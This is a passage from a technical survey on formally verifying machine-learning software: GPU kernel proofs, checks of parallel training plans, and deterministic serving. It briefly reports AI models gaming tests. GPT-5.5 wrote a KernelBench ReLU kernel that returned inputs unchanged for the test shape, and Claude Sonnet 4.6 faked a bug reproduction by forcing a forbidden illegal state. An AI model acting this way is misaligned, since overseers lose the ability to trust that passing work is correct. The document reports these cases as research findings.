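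Cheng and colleagues applied Specula to 48 open-source systems and found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. They had reported 89 to the developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. One bug was a deadlock in a library of the GCC compiler that had gone unnoticed for at least five years. It occurs only if a thread finishes its task after all the others have gone to sleep, which rarely happens in ordinary tests. Checking a typical system took 3.7 hours and cost $57, whereas earlier models had taken the researchers months of expert work.

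On five of the systems, the researchers compared Specula with the coding agent Claude Code working alone. Both used Claude Opus 4.8.

| | Conformance | Required properties | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | 70% | 84% | 2 |
| Claude Code with standard TLA+ tools | 75% | 82% | 3 |
| Specula | 100% | 100% | 62 |

The standard tools hardly helped, because the agent already knew TLA+ and lacked feedback from the running code. A score of 100 percent means the model passed every check on the recorded runs, but the researchers say it can still differ from the code in ways they did not catch.

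The results also depend on the language model. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, Specula found only 10 of the 62 bugs. In six cases it also faked the reproduction of a false bug by putting the system into an illegal state, which the instructions forbid, but it never did this with Opus 4.8.

Like Specula, the project described in Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) uses trace checking with AI-assisted TLA+ models. It models the Raft libraries from Etcd and HashiCorp.

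None of Specula's 48 systems trains or serves a neural network or runs an agent. The published checks of agent software against a formal model are much smaller, such as the one by Nandi and colleagues on their payment service. Agent protocols should suit trace checking because they consist of messages, which are easy to log. The closest example among the 48 is SPDM, a protocol that hardware components use to authenticate one another. Specula found 36 bugs in two implementations of it.

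## Can a GPU kernel be proved to compute the intended mathematics?

Engineers usually check a GPU kernel by differential testing, which compares its outputs with those of the same operation in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. They ignore small differences because the two programs may round differently. The PyTorch code can also serve as the specification for a proof. Multiplying two matrices takes one line of PyTorch, while a fast kernel can take hundreds, so a person can check the specification far more easily than the kernel.

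### Why tests miss errors

A GPU kernel runs in thousands of threads at once, each working on its own part of the data. Thirty-two threads form a warp, and one or more warps form a block, whose threads exchange data through a small shared memory. Threads can run in any order, so programmers insert barriers, at which each thread waits for the others. In a data race, two threads access the same memory cell, at least one writes to it, and no barrier separates the accesses, so the result may depend on timing.

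Tests can miss a data race if the timing on the test machine always happens to be harmless. A much-cited NVIDIA tutorial presents seven increasingly fast kernels for adding up numbers. The last three rely on the threads of a warp staying in step without a barrier, which NVIDIA no longer guarantees. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, found data races in all three with their tool Volta. They also warn that the tolerance for rounding can hide real mistakes, such as a missing step for clipping large values.

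Language models now write many kernels, and some of these kernels pass the tests without computing the intended function. KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 kernel-writing tasks, draws its test inputs from between 0 and 1. One task is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had the same shape as in the tests and, if so, returned it unchanged. Because the test inputs contained no negative numbers, the output was correct, and the kernel appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch. For any other shape it computed ReLU properly, so tests with varied shapes would not have exposed it either.

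*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reran the benchmark with hidden tests that also tripled the inputs, divided them by 100 or reversed their signs. These tests alone affected the results on 11.6 percent of the problems. The average speed of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's to 0.88 times, but most of that drop came from a fairer comparison that let PyTorch use the GPU's faster arithmetic. Among 453 kernels that passed the stricter tests and beat PyTorch, an audit by two language models and a person found four more that still exploited the test inputs.

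### How LARK builds a proof

*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to prove that a kernel agrees with PyTorch on every input of a given size. Its main example multiplies two matrices, A and B, in about 300 lines of PTX, the low-level language that NVIDIA's CUDA compiles to. Each block of 32 threads computes one tile of the result. The threads copy a slab of A and a slab of B into shared memory, multiply the slabs, add the product to a running total, and repeat this sixteen times.

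The threads must wait at a barrier before they copy the next slab. Otherwise, a fast thread can overwrite numbers that a slower one is still reading. A kernel without the barrier can still pass every test, because all 32 threads may finish reading in time on a particular GPU, even though PTX does not guarantee it.

The proof needs a formal model of the GPU, which the developers wrote in Lean before they saw any kernel. Each state of the model contains every thread's registers and position in the program, as well as all the memories. A table defines each instruction as a mathematical function. To check the table, the developers ran each instruction on a real GPU with random operands and compared the results. They found that they had defined one instruction as e^x when the hardware computes 2^x. A fixed program, not an AI, reads the kernel's text into Lean. It then prints the Lean version back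 as text, which must match the original byte for byte.

A proof about every possible order of thousands of threads would be impractical. The model therefore runs the threads one after another between barriers, which is legitimate only if their order makes no difference. LARK has to prove this first. For each stretch between two barriers, let W(i) be the memory cells that thread i writes and R(i) those it reads. For any two different threads i and j, Lean must accept a proof that

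W(i) ∩ W(j) = ∅ and W(i) ∩ R(j) = ∅

LARK requires that no thread write a cell that another thread reads or writes in the same stretch. If the matrix kernel lacks its barrier, reading one slab and copying the next fall into the same stretch. The proof then fails, and LARK reports two threads that conflict over one shared cell, which shows where the barrier belongs. LARK applies the same condition to whole warps and blocks. It relies on one result it does not prove, from Lipton in 1975, which implies that threads without such conflicts reach the same final state in any order.

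Next, an AI agent divides the kernel into segments. The Lean version of the kernel follows the program instruction by instruction and contains jumps instead of loops, so it has no loop counter to use in a proof by induction. The agent rewrites the sixteen rounds as one loop body with a counter, and Lean checks a proof that the rewritten version always gives the same result as the original. If the division is wrong, the proof fails, which happened twice when GPT-6 Luna made a mistake in its segments.

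Agents then prove that the segments together compute what PyTorch computes. For the matrices, a suitable invariant is that after j rounds the running total equals the product of the first 16j columns of A and the first 16j rows of B. After sixteen rounds, the running total is the block's tile of AB. Segments help mainly with complicated kernels. For FlashAttention, a fast method for the attention step of language models, a proof without segments used 29 percent more input tokens, but for two short kernels, proofs without them used fewer.

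### The theorem

For a kernel K and a PyTorch specification S, the finished theorem is

∀ x ∈ D, ∀ σ ∈ Σ: In(σ, x) ⟹ ⟦K⟧(σ)↓ ∧ Out(⟦K⟧(σ)) = ⟦S⟧(x)

- D is the set of permitted inputs, so in the example x is a pair of matrices (A, B).
- Σ is the set of states of the model GPU. In(σ, x) means that σ holds the input x at the agreed place in memory, that the inputs and outputs do not overlap, and that the kernel starts with the agreed number of threads.
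- ⟦K⟧(σ) is the state in which the kernel ends if it starts from σ. The arrow ↓ means that every run finishes without a fault and reaches this same state, whatever the order of the threads.
- Out reads the result from the agreed place in memory, and ⟦S⟧(x) is the result that PyTorch's definition gives, here AB.

The theorem assumes nothing about the starting state except In, so it cannot hold for a kernel whose result depends on numbers left over from an earlier program. LARK also proves that for every input, some state satisfies In, which means the theorem is not true merely because its assumptions can never be met.

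The theorem covers all values of the matrix entries but only one pair of matrix sizes. In the benchmark, A is 64 by 256 and B is 256 by 512. Any other sizes need a new proof. The Lean definition of the PyTorch operation is part of the trusted base, and an AI agent helped write it. The developers tested the definition against PyTorch on random inputs but did not prove it correct.

### What LARK has verified

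The language model GLM 5.3 was tested on twelve single operations from the KernelCraft benchmark and completed the proof for 10 kernels in PTX, 10 in AMD's language HIP and 9 in CUDA. Two smaller models proved only the three simplest operations, which treat each number separately. Opus 5.5 proved all five fused kernels, which combine several operations and include FlashAttention. The benchmark's PTX kernels beat the fastest vendor library in 11 of the 14 cases where one exists, at the sizes tested, so they are not slow versions chosen to make the proof easy.

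In PTX and CUDA, all four models failed on the same two kernels, always at the step where the proof must follow one warp through a long chain of matrix instructions. LARK found nothing wrong with either kernel, so a failed proof attempt is not evidence of a bug. GLM 5.3 cost about $73 per proved kernel, including failed attempts. At that price, proofs are better suited to a kernel about to go into use than to the many variants an agent tries during development.

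The team also made 42 faulty kernels, each with one change such as a removed barrier or a wrong loop bound, and LARK certified none of them. This is reassuring but not a hard test, since a system that often fails to certify correct kernels will also fail to certify most faulty ones.

The team also took ten kernels from widely used open-source software for running and training language models. LARK verified nine of them, but the team had to adapt all ten first, and eight of the nine theorems are about a kernel that differs in some way from the published one. Several of the adapted kernels use 32-bit indices instead of 64-bit ones. Another kernel multiplies by weights stored in 4 bits, and its adapted version leaves out the step that unpacks them, so the theorem does not cover that step, which people might especially want checked.

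The tenth kernel, from the llm.c project, computes a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. In its last pass, a thread can read an output cell while another thread in the same block writes to it. The kernel discards the value read, so no test of the output could reveal the race, and the race does no harm on the sizes tested. LARK rejects even harmless races, so it verified the kernel only after Zhang and colleagues made a one-line change that moved the read inside an existing check on the index.

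### Rounding and memory limits

The model treats every floating-point number as an exact real number, so LARK's theorem does not cover rounding or overflow. The developers rely on testing against PyTorch, with a stated tolerance, for these. An example from an earlier system shows how exact arithmetic can hide overflow. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof that max(0, x) equals (x + |x|)/2 for all whole numbers x. But in 32-bit floating point, the second formula returns infinity for x = 2 × 10^38, because x + |x| is too large to store.

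Memory in LARK's model is unlimited, so a kernel that writes past the end of its allocated memory can still satisfy the theorem if it also puts the right result in the right place. On a real GPU, such a write could destroy other data. Out-of-bounds reads can also go unnoticed. Driscoll and colleagues had 64 threads read an array of 48 numbers. On three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, the last 16 threads received zeros and NVIDIA's checking tool reported nothing, though Volta does catch this error.

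ProofWright also addresses memory errors with a program verifier called VerCors. In VerCors, the permissions for each memory cell add up to at most 1. A thread needs the whole permission to write to a cell, but any fraction is enough to read it. Several threads can therefore read a cell at the same time, but no other thread can access it while one is writing. VerCors also requires a proof that each cell lies within its array. Language-model agents add the necessary annotations to the CUDA code in about three minutes per kernel on average.

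ProofWright proved 74 percent of the kernels for KernelBench's simplest level free of races and illegal memory accesses, but proved agreement with PyTorch for only 14 percent. Those kernels all process each number separately, and a person still had to check one step of the translation. Chatterjee and colleagues also show a kernel written by GPT-4.1 that passed its tests and NVIDIA's race checker even though two blocks could write to the same element. In the code they print, this can happen only if a block has one or two threads, far fewer than usual, so the tests and the race checker were unlikely to detect it.

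### Comparing two kernels with Volta

Volta compares a fast kernel with a simple reference kernel instead of with PyTorch. It runs both on symbols in place of numbers, so that each output becomes a formula. For two scores a and b, the simple softmax kernel gives

e^a / (e^a + e^b)

as its first output. FlashAttention subtracts the larger score, m, from each exponent so that the powers do not become too large to store. Its formula is

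e^(a−m) / (e^(a−m) + e^(b−m))

The factor e^(−m) cancels, and the two formulas are equal for all real numbers.

While it runs a kernel, Volta records which thread has read or written each cell since the last barrier. In the simple softmax, each thread stores one power in shared memory and then adds up all the powers. If the barrier between these two steps is missing, Volta records thread 0's read of the second cell and reports a race when thread 1 writes to it. Volta tries only one order of the threads. This is enough because, by a theorem that Driscoll and colleagues checked in the proof assistant Agda, if one order reveals no race and no deadlock, every order gives the same formulas.

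Volta accepts only kernels whose thread count and data sizes are fixed in advance, and whose branches and memory addresses don't depend on the data. Most kernels for matrix products, convolutions and attention qualify. Kernels that pick the largest of a set of values do not, because each comparison determines what happens next. Some large models use such kernels to choose which part of the network handles a word.

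For the class it accepts, Volta's method is complete as well as sound. Soundness means that two kernels it declares equal really are equal over the real numbers. Completeness means that if it finds two formulas unequal, some input gives different outputs, so it never rejects a correct kernel merely because the proof was hard. The argument applies to formulas that can be written as

p₁(x)·e^(h₁(x)) + … + pₙ(x)·e^(hₙ(x))

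where the p's and h's are polynomials and the h's are all different, even after any constant terms have moved into the p's. Such a sum is zero everywhere only if every p is zero. With one variable, the reason is that the fastest-growing exponential eventually outweighs all the others, so nothing can cancel it and its coefficient must be zero. The same argument then applies to the remaining terms. To compare two formulas, Volta subtracts one from the other, collects the terms and looks at the coefficients. The guarantee does not extend to exponentials inside exponentials, which Volta can only try to simplify.

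Each comparison in the published experiments took less than three minutes. One of them involved a convolution kernel that a language model had optimized to run at 1.8 times PyTorch's speed. Volta also verified three FlashAttention kernels for which the solver Z3 returned "unknown".

Volta's trusted base is larger than LARK's, because Volta is an unverified program and someone must check that the reference kernel is right. In the experiments, Volta also compared only the first block of each kernel, on the assumption that the other blocks behave the same way. It could therefore miss a mistake in how the last block handles the edge of a matrix.

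### Proofs about the rounded numbers

Like LARK, Volta uses exact real numbers. Its developers defend this choice by arguing that fast kernels reorder long sums, which changes the rounding, so a checker that required identical results would reject most of them. A proof could instead bound the difference, but Driscoll and colleagues object that the worst case for a reordered sum is huge and occurs only for contrived inputs.

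In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026), fixed programs translate both the PyTorch code and the CUDA kernel into Lean, and an agent proves that the two translations return exactly the same 32-bit floating-point value. The specification sets the order of additions in each sum, so a kernel that adds in a different order fails verification. PyTorch's own GPU code may also use a different order, so a verified kernel's result can still differ slightly from PyTorch's.

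Functions such as the exponential need special treatment because the floating-point standard does not specify how to round them. The Lean translation represents the exponential as a symbol, exp, with no assumed properties. For the sigmoid function, both the specification and the kernel compute 1/(1 + exp(−x)), so the proof succeeds whatever exp is. On another task, GPT-5.6 Terra replaced the exponential with a faster approximation. Lean represents the approximation as a different symbol, so the proof failed and the model switched back.

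The method found errors that cannot be represented in exact arithmetic. Floating-point numbers include a negative zero. In one kernel, Claude Opus 5 wrote ReLU as "if y is less than 0, return 0, otherwise y". When y is negative zero, this returns negative zero, but the specification requires ordinary zero. This difference rarely matters. A softmax kernel by GPT-5.6 Terra had a more serious fault. Its maximum function ignores NaN, the value for an invalid result such as 0/0, while the specification passes it on, so a user of the kernel might never notice that an earlier calculation had failed. GPT-5.6 Terra did not correct this in five attempts.

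Some rejections were unjustified. After the negative-zero error, Opus 5 tried "less than or equal to 0", which agrees with the specification on every input, but this was rejected because the automated proof failed.

Browne and colleagues gave both models 30 KernelBench problems and required VerCors to verify each kernel's memory accesses and freedom from races:

| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
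|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the specification, in Lean | 30 | 18 |
| Safe memory accesses and no races, in VerCors | 23 | 23 |
| Both | 22 | 11 |

The Lean proof and the VerCors proof are about different programs. The Lean proof covers a translation in which the threads run one after another, and the translator assumes that the original has no races. VerCors checks the original CUDA code for races, but no theorem connects the two results, so the trusted base includes the translator. It also includes the automated solver that supplies many of the Lean proofs. The exp function must also be the same in PyTorch and in the kernel, which is true if both run on the same GPU and call the same library, but may not be if PyTorch runs on a CPU.

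## Can conversion and parallel training be proved to preserve the model?

A network chains together many operations of the kind a single GPU kernel performs, and a computation graph describes the chain. Each node is an operation, such as a matrix product or a softmax, and each edge carries a tensor (a table of numbers with any number of axes) from one operation to the next. The graph has no loops, so a program can go through the nodes in an order that puts each operation after the ones that produce its inputs.

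One model usually exists in several versions. A researcher writes it in PyTorch as if it would run on a single device with unlimited capacity. A training framework turns that code into a plan for hundreds or thousands of GPUs. After training, an exporter may convert the network to an exchange format such as ONNX, and a compiler merges and rearranges its operations. The serving software may contain a separately written version. Engineers call all of these "the model", but a theorem about one version applies to another only if the conversion preserved what the model computes.

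### How the proved version and the running version drift apart

TorchLean is a library for writing, running and verifying neural networks in Lean. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways a property can be proved for one version of a model while another version runs.

Some exporters run the model once and record the operations it performs. If the model's code switches to a different method for long texts, a recording made with a short text contains only the ordinary method, so a proof about the exported graph does not cover how the original model handles long texts.

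Most proofs about networks also assume exact numbers, but deployed networks round their calculations. George and colleagues cite 2020 work by Jia and Rinard that used rounding errors to refute claims that a verified network was robust.

The layout of a tensor can also change without any visible sign. Suppose a program stores the numbers 1 to 6 and needs a table with two rows and three columns. It can fill the rows in order, or it can fill a table with three rows and two columns and then swap rows and columns:

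```
1 2 3        1 3 5
4 5 6        2 4 6
```

Both tables have the right shape, so the next operation accepts either one.

Masks cause similar problems. A language model learns to predict each word from the words before it, and a mask hides the later ones. If one version has a faulty mask, its predictions draw on later words. That version still runs and produces plausible numbers, but a proof about a version with the correct mask does not apply to it.

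### One graph, several kinds of number

In TorchLean, people define the network once, and the library turns it into a single graph that serves for running, training and proving. The definition of each operation leaves open what kind of number it works on. For a graph G, the notation ⟦G⟧_α means the function that G computes when its numbers are of kind α. A tiny graph that computes (x + 1) − x shows the difference:

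| Kind of number | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact real numbers | 16,777,216 | 1 |
| 32-bit floating point | 16,777,216 | 0 |
| Intervals | Any x from 0 to 1 | Between 0 and 2 |
| Affine forms | Any x from 0 to 1 | 1 |

In the 32-bit case, rounding removes the 1. The interval calculation treats the two x's as unrelated and combines the largest x + 1 with the smallest x, so its answer is true but loose. Affine forms record how each value depends on the input, so the x's cancel. Intervals and affine forms are the basis of certified bounds, which a later section covers.

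TorchLean makes a tensor's shape part of its type, so Lean rejects a network whose tensor shapes do not match. The programmer must also state how a short list of numbers extends over a larger table. In PyTorch, three numbers meant for the columns of a 3 by 3 table can be applied to its rows instead without raising an error.

For 32-bit arithmetic, the library includes a bit-by-bit model written in Lean. George and colleagues proved that its basic operations return the exact result, correctly rounded, as long as no overflow or invalid value occurs. The model runs much more slowly than PyTorch. One step in a search for a neural network controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds with the Lean model.

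### What TorchLean proves about derivatives

Training a network requires calculating how a small change in each weight would change the loss, which measures the network's error. Automatic differentiation does this by going backwards through the graph and multiplying derivatives. When several operations use the same value, it must add their contributions. For y = x² + 3x at x = 2, the square contributes 4 and the product contributes 3, so the derivative is 7. A program that overwrote one contribution with the other would return 3 or 4, and training would continue with the wrong derivative.

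George and colleagues prove that the backward pass is right for every well-typed graph over the real numbers:

backprop(G, x, s) = (D⟦G⟧(x))ᵀ s

Here D⟦G⟧(x) is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, and s gives each output a multiplier. In training, the only output is the loss and s is 1, so the result is the gradient, the list of derivatives that the optimizer uses to adjust the model's weights.

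The theorem assumes that each operation's derivative rule is correct, which has to be proved once per operation. It also needs extra conditions at points where an operation has no derivative, such as ReLU at zero. The theorem applies to exact arithmetic, so it does not bound the rounding error in a computed gradient.

On a GPU, TorchLean calls ordinary CUDA code, including NVIDIA's library for matrix products and kernels for attention. Lean has only the names and types of these functions. Each function is meant to approximately match the 32-bit version of its operation, under stated conditions on memory layout, rounding and the order of additions. Where developers have only tested this, TorchLean records it as an assumption, so all of this GPU code remains in the trusted base. TorchLean also covers far fewer operations than PyTorch.

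### A product split over two devices

Large models are trained on many devices, and dividing the work among them creates another version of the graph. The frameworks combine three methods. In data parallelism, each device has a copy of the network and works on different examples. In pipeline parallelism, the devices hold different layers. In tensor parallelism, they each compute part of a single operation.

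Suppose the operation multiplies (1, 2, 3, 4) by (1, 1, 1, 1) entry by entry and adds the results, which gives 10. One device takes the first two numbers and gets 3, and the other takes the last two and gets 7. An "all-reduce" step then adds the partial results and gives both devices the total, 10.

If a bug makes the step average instead of add, both devices continue with the same wrong value, 5, and nothing crashes. Training may still appear to proceed, because the optimizer adjusts the weights to reduce the loss computed from the halved products. The error could surface much later, when someone runs the trained weights on a single device and the product is twice as large as it was in training.

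Parallel training can be tested by comparing its numbers with those from a single device, but the tolerance for rounding can hide real mistakes, as it can with GPU kernels. The largest models also can't be trained on a single device. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) counted 79 bugs of this general kind in the records of three training frameworks. One of them, a wrong scaling of the loss in NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, took months of discussion to locate.

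### Proving a training plan correct with TrainVerify

TrainVerify compares the graph for one device with the graph for many. Its definition of equivalence covers every tensor t in the original graph:

∀ x: t(x) = t₁(x) ⊕ … ⊕ tₙ(x)

The tᵢ are the tensors on the devices that correspond to t. The symbol ⊕ stands for how they should combine, which may be adding them, joining them end to end, or checking that they are identical copies. The framework has to supply this correspondence, which Lu and colleagues call lineage.

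For the product above, the lineage says "add". TrainVerify replaces the numbers with symbols and asks the solver Z3 whether

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) + (a₃b₃ + a₄b₄) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + a₄b₄

holds for all values. It does. With the averaging bug, the left side is half as large, and Z3 returns numbers for which the two sides differ.

A formula for a whole language model would be too large for the solver, so TrainVerify splits both graphs into matching stages. For each stage, it assumes that the inputs correspond and proves that the outputs do. If every stage passes, the complete graphs are equivalent. The stages can be checked in parallel because each check assumes what the others are meant to prove, so it doesn't need their results first.

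It also shrinks the tensors. When a product of two lists of 4,096 numbers is split over two devices, each list shrinks to four numbers, because each device must still have two products to add. Lu and colleagues prove that the result also holds for the full-size tensors. Most operations apply one formula throughout the tensor and move through it in regular steps, so agreement at neighbouring positions implies agreement everywhere, just as two points determine a straight line. Operations without this regular pattern, such as picking the largest values, need separate treatment.

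Lu and colleagues verified complete training plans, including the backward pass, on a server with 32 processor cores and 1.34 terabytes of memory:

| Model | GPUs in the plan | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 512 | 0.2 hours |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 8,192 | 8.0 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 2,048 | 9.0 hours |

That is short compared with weeks of training. The team also recreated 14 known bugs in plans for the smallest Llama model, and TrainVerify caught each one in less than a minute. One typical bug is an all-reduce among the wrong devices. For example, if four GPUs are split into pairs and each pair handles half of the examples, the all-reduce should add results only within each pair. If it includes all four GPUs, it mixes results from the two halves.

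TrainVerify also found new faults in nnScaler, the Microsoft framework it works with. In one, nnScaler divided a text among devices but did not divide the table of word positions to match, so each device treated its part as the beginning of the text. Another left values in the plan that no operation had produced, but this was harmless because the fault did not appear in the code nnScaler generated from the plan.

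That harmless fault shows that the running code can differ from the plan, and the proof covers only the plan. The proof uses exact numbers and assumes that the kernels and communication libraries are correct. Both graphs come from nnScaler, which produces one plan for a single GPU and another for many. If nnScaler mistranslated an operation in the researcher's code in the same way both times, the plans would agree and the proof would succeed. TrainVerify also cannot yet check Megatron-LM directly, because that framework does not produce a graph with lineage.

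### Rewriting one graph into the other

People often show that two formulas are equal by rewriting one step by step until it matches the other. Scalify, a tool described by Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks*, applies this method to two computational graphs. It puts both into an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal, and applies rewrite rules that add expressions and merge groups but never delete anything. If the two graphs' outputs end up in the same group, the graphs are equivalent.

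In the two-device example, Scalify uses one rule to identify that each device holds part of a sum, and another to establish that an all-reduce that adds the parts gives the original result. No rule equates their average with that result, so the outputs stay in separate groups, and Scalify reports the line of code where the graphs stop matching.

Many layers of a language model have the same structure, so Scalify checks one and reuses the result. It verified the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 in 2 minutes and 37 seconds on a machine with six processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. Zulkifli and colleagues write that TrainVerify takes days on this model, but the published TrainVerify paper reports eight hours. The tasks also differ, because Scalify checked graphs for running the model on 32 processor cores of Amazon's AI chips, without the backward pass. Scalify does not yet support pipeline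 parallelism.

Scalify found 17 of 19 known bugs and five new ones in Amazon's software. The two known bugs it missed arose outside the compiled graph. One of the new bugs was a layout error like the one with the numbers 1 to 6. Unlike TrainVerify, Scalify also detects when the two versions use different numerical precision.

Scalify can fail to verify a correct graph if it lacks the right rule. A wrong rule would be more serious, because it could let a faulty graph pass. Scalify's rules and operations consist of about 6,500 lines of handwritten code, all of it in the trusted base. *TensorRight* (2025) addresses the risk of wrong rules by verifying rewrite rules themselves. It shows that a counterexample with many axes can be turned into one with fewer, so a solver needs to check only small cases.

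### Two implementations by different teams

Both tools start from one program and its split version. The problem is harder when two teams have written the same model separately, as with the reference version in Hugging Face's Transformers library and the faster one in vLLM, which serves models to users. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, March 2026) presents Emerge, a tool for this case.

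Emerge runs both versions on the same input and looks for places where their numbers nearly match. It guesses rewrite rules from these matches. For example, one version of GPT-2 stores a weight matrix with the rows and columns swapped relative to the other, and the two versions use differently named operations to multiply by it. Emerge proposes a rule that equates the two multiplications, checks it, and reuses it in later layers.

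Emerge uses Z3 to prove rules for rearranging tensors and for simple arithmetic, but it only tests rules for matrix products and attention kernels on random inputs. A verdict of "equivalent" can therefore rest partly on tests, and Emerge labels each rule as proved or tested.

It matched the two versions of every model in a benchmark of five model families, in 11 to 350 seconds each. It also found 10 of 13 known bugs and eight new ones, which developers confirmed. In GPT-2, both libraries ignored a setting for scaling attention scores when users chose certain faster kernels. Two of the three bugs it missed were on branches that the test input did not trigger. Exporters that record a single run have the same weakness.

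### Faults behind a falling loss

Amazon's Plumbline, by contrast, validates training with experiments. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied it to five models in three training frameworks in September and October 2026 and found 61 problems. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning that training continued without an error while the loss fell. At least 16 of the silent problems occurred in runs that passed the checks for stable training.

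The normal-looking loss curves concealed serious faults:

- When a framework loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it swapped the rows and columns of a weight matrix in all 32 "experts", the parts among which the model chooses. The matrices are square, so their shape revealed nothing. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it fell and the run passed.
- In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, split over eight devices, some weights received eight times their gradient. The devices had already added their results and then added them again, as if the two devices above had each contributed 10 and continued with 20.
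- In a run that stored its weights in a 16-bit format, 92 percent of the sampled weights that a step should have changed stayed the same. The changes were too small for the format and were lost in rounding.
- In training GLM-5.3-Flash, the software ignored the marker that ends a reply, so the model did not learn to stop.

Plumbline finds such faults by comparing each part of training with a reference that the code under test did not produce. To check a training step, it computes the gradient g in the framework and a reference gradient r with the model's official code, on an ordinary processor at higher precision. The relative difference is

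s = ‖g − r‖ / ‖r‖

The step fails if s is more than four times the normal noise, which Wen and colleagues measure by repeating a run and by changing the precision of the reference. In the cases they examined, s was at most 3.44 times the noise for steps without a known defect and at least 4.35 times for defective steps that failed. The 4.35 figure excludes any defective steps that passed, so it does not indicate how many smaller errors the check misses.

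Other checks are exact. Before loading a model, Plumbline fills every weight with an invalid value, so any weight the loader skips is easy to detect. To test the export, it trains for one step with a learning rate of zero and checks that the exported weights equal the originals bit for bit.

Of the four faults above, TrainVerify is designed to rule out only faults like the eightfold gradient. It uses exact numbers, so it cannot detect lost updates. It uses the same symbols for the weights in both graphs, so it cannot detect that a loader has rearranged them. It also does not check how the training text was prepared, because that happens outside the graph. Wen and colleagues add that two plans from the same framework share that framework's code for a new model, so comparing them can miss a fault in that code.

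Plumbline's verdicts cover only the settings and examples it tested, and its check of a training step uses only a model's first layers. Plumbline also needs a trusted reference. The step check gave no verdict on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's layers because Hugging Face's library had no version of the model at the time.

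## Can serving software be proved not to change a model's answers?

A trained network should always produce the same logits for the same text. Logits are the scores it gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Serving software such as vLLM or SGLang runs the network for many users at once, and how it groups and divides their requests varies from moment to moment. This variation should affect only speed, but in practice it also changes the logits and sometimes the answer.

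### How a server shares the work

A language model first processes the prompt's tokens together, in a phase called prefill, and then produces the answer one token at a time, in a phase called decode. For every token, the model computes lists of numbers called keys and values, which it uses in the attention step for later tokens. The server keeps them in GPU memory, in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

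To use the GPU well, the server runs tokens from several requests through the network together, which is called batching. It may also process a long prompt in chunks, in separate steps. If two prompts begin with the same text, the server can compute the keys and values for that text once and reuse them. When memory runs short, it deletes some keys and values and recomputes them later if necessary.

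All of these can change the order in which a GPU kernel adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds. When a batch has many requests, each core of the GPU can compute one request's whole sum. When it has only a few, that would leave most cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial results. Thinking Machines identified this as the main reason why the same prompt gets different answers even when the model always picks the highest-scoring token. The results of the kernels that run language models usually don't depend on the order in which threads finish, though people often blame it for the differences. An identical batch gives identical results, but a user can't control which other requests are in the batch.

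Chunking has a similar effect. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) gives an example in which two users each send a 6,000-token prompt to a server that processes at most 8,192 tokens per step. The attention kernel adds up its results in units of 2,048 tokens. If the server fills the first step, it takes 2,192 tokens from the second prompt, which cuts that prompt's second unit after 144 tokens. Where the cut falls depends on the length of the other user's prompt. SGLang's deterministic mode therefore postpones the whole unit to the next step.

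The cache can also shift the block boundaries. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles cached and new tokens separately. With 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. Without the cache, the same 128 tokens fill exactly four blocks, so the kernel groups its additions differently.

The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have almost equal scores. Thinking Machines sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". Such changes are hard to predict. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a smaller Qwen model that gave the same answer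 when the prompt ran alone and in batches of 32 and 128 copies, but in a batch of 8 its answer differed from the 58th token onward.

### A definition of deterministic inference

In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define what it means for a server to avoid all such effects, and prove that a server they built meets the definition. Two requests with the same prompt and the same initial state of the sampler, which picks each token from the logits, must get bit-for-bit identical logits and identical tokens at every position that both answers have reached. Because the condition includes the sampler's state, the definition also covers randomly sampled answers, as long as both requests start from the same random seed.

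In symbols, for any two runs T₁ and T₂ of the server and any requests r₁ in T₁ and r₂ in T₂,

r₁.prompt = r₂.prompt ∧ r₁.sampler₀ = r₂.sampler₀ ⟹ view(r₁, T₁) ⪯ view(r₂, T₂) ∨ view(r₂, T₂) ⪯ view(r₁, T₁)

- view(r, T) is the list of outputs that request r received during run T. Each output consists of the logits and the chosen token.
- The sign ⪯ means that the first list is identical to the beginning of the second.
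- Both runs have the same configuration W, which comprises the network's weights, the number formats, and everything about the hardware and software that can affect a value.

The definition compares only the common beginning because the two runs can end at different points. A busy server may have produced 20 tokens of an answer when a quiet one has produced 50. Those 20 tokens must match the quiet server's first 20. If the definition required equal lists, the busy server would violate it by being slow. The definition is therefore a safety property, and a server that never answers also satisfies it.

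A tester needs two answers to the same prompt to find a violation of this definition, whereas the rule about hotel payments could be checked on a single run. The definition doesn't mention batches, chunks or caches, so it applies to any server, however it organizes its work.

### Tests of vLLM and SGLang

Both vLLM and SGLang offer modes meant to give repeatable results, using kernels that add in the same order for every batch size. Qin and colleagues tested these modes on two small open models, Llama3.1-8B and Gemma3-4B, and compared the complete logits in four situations:

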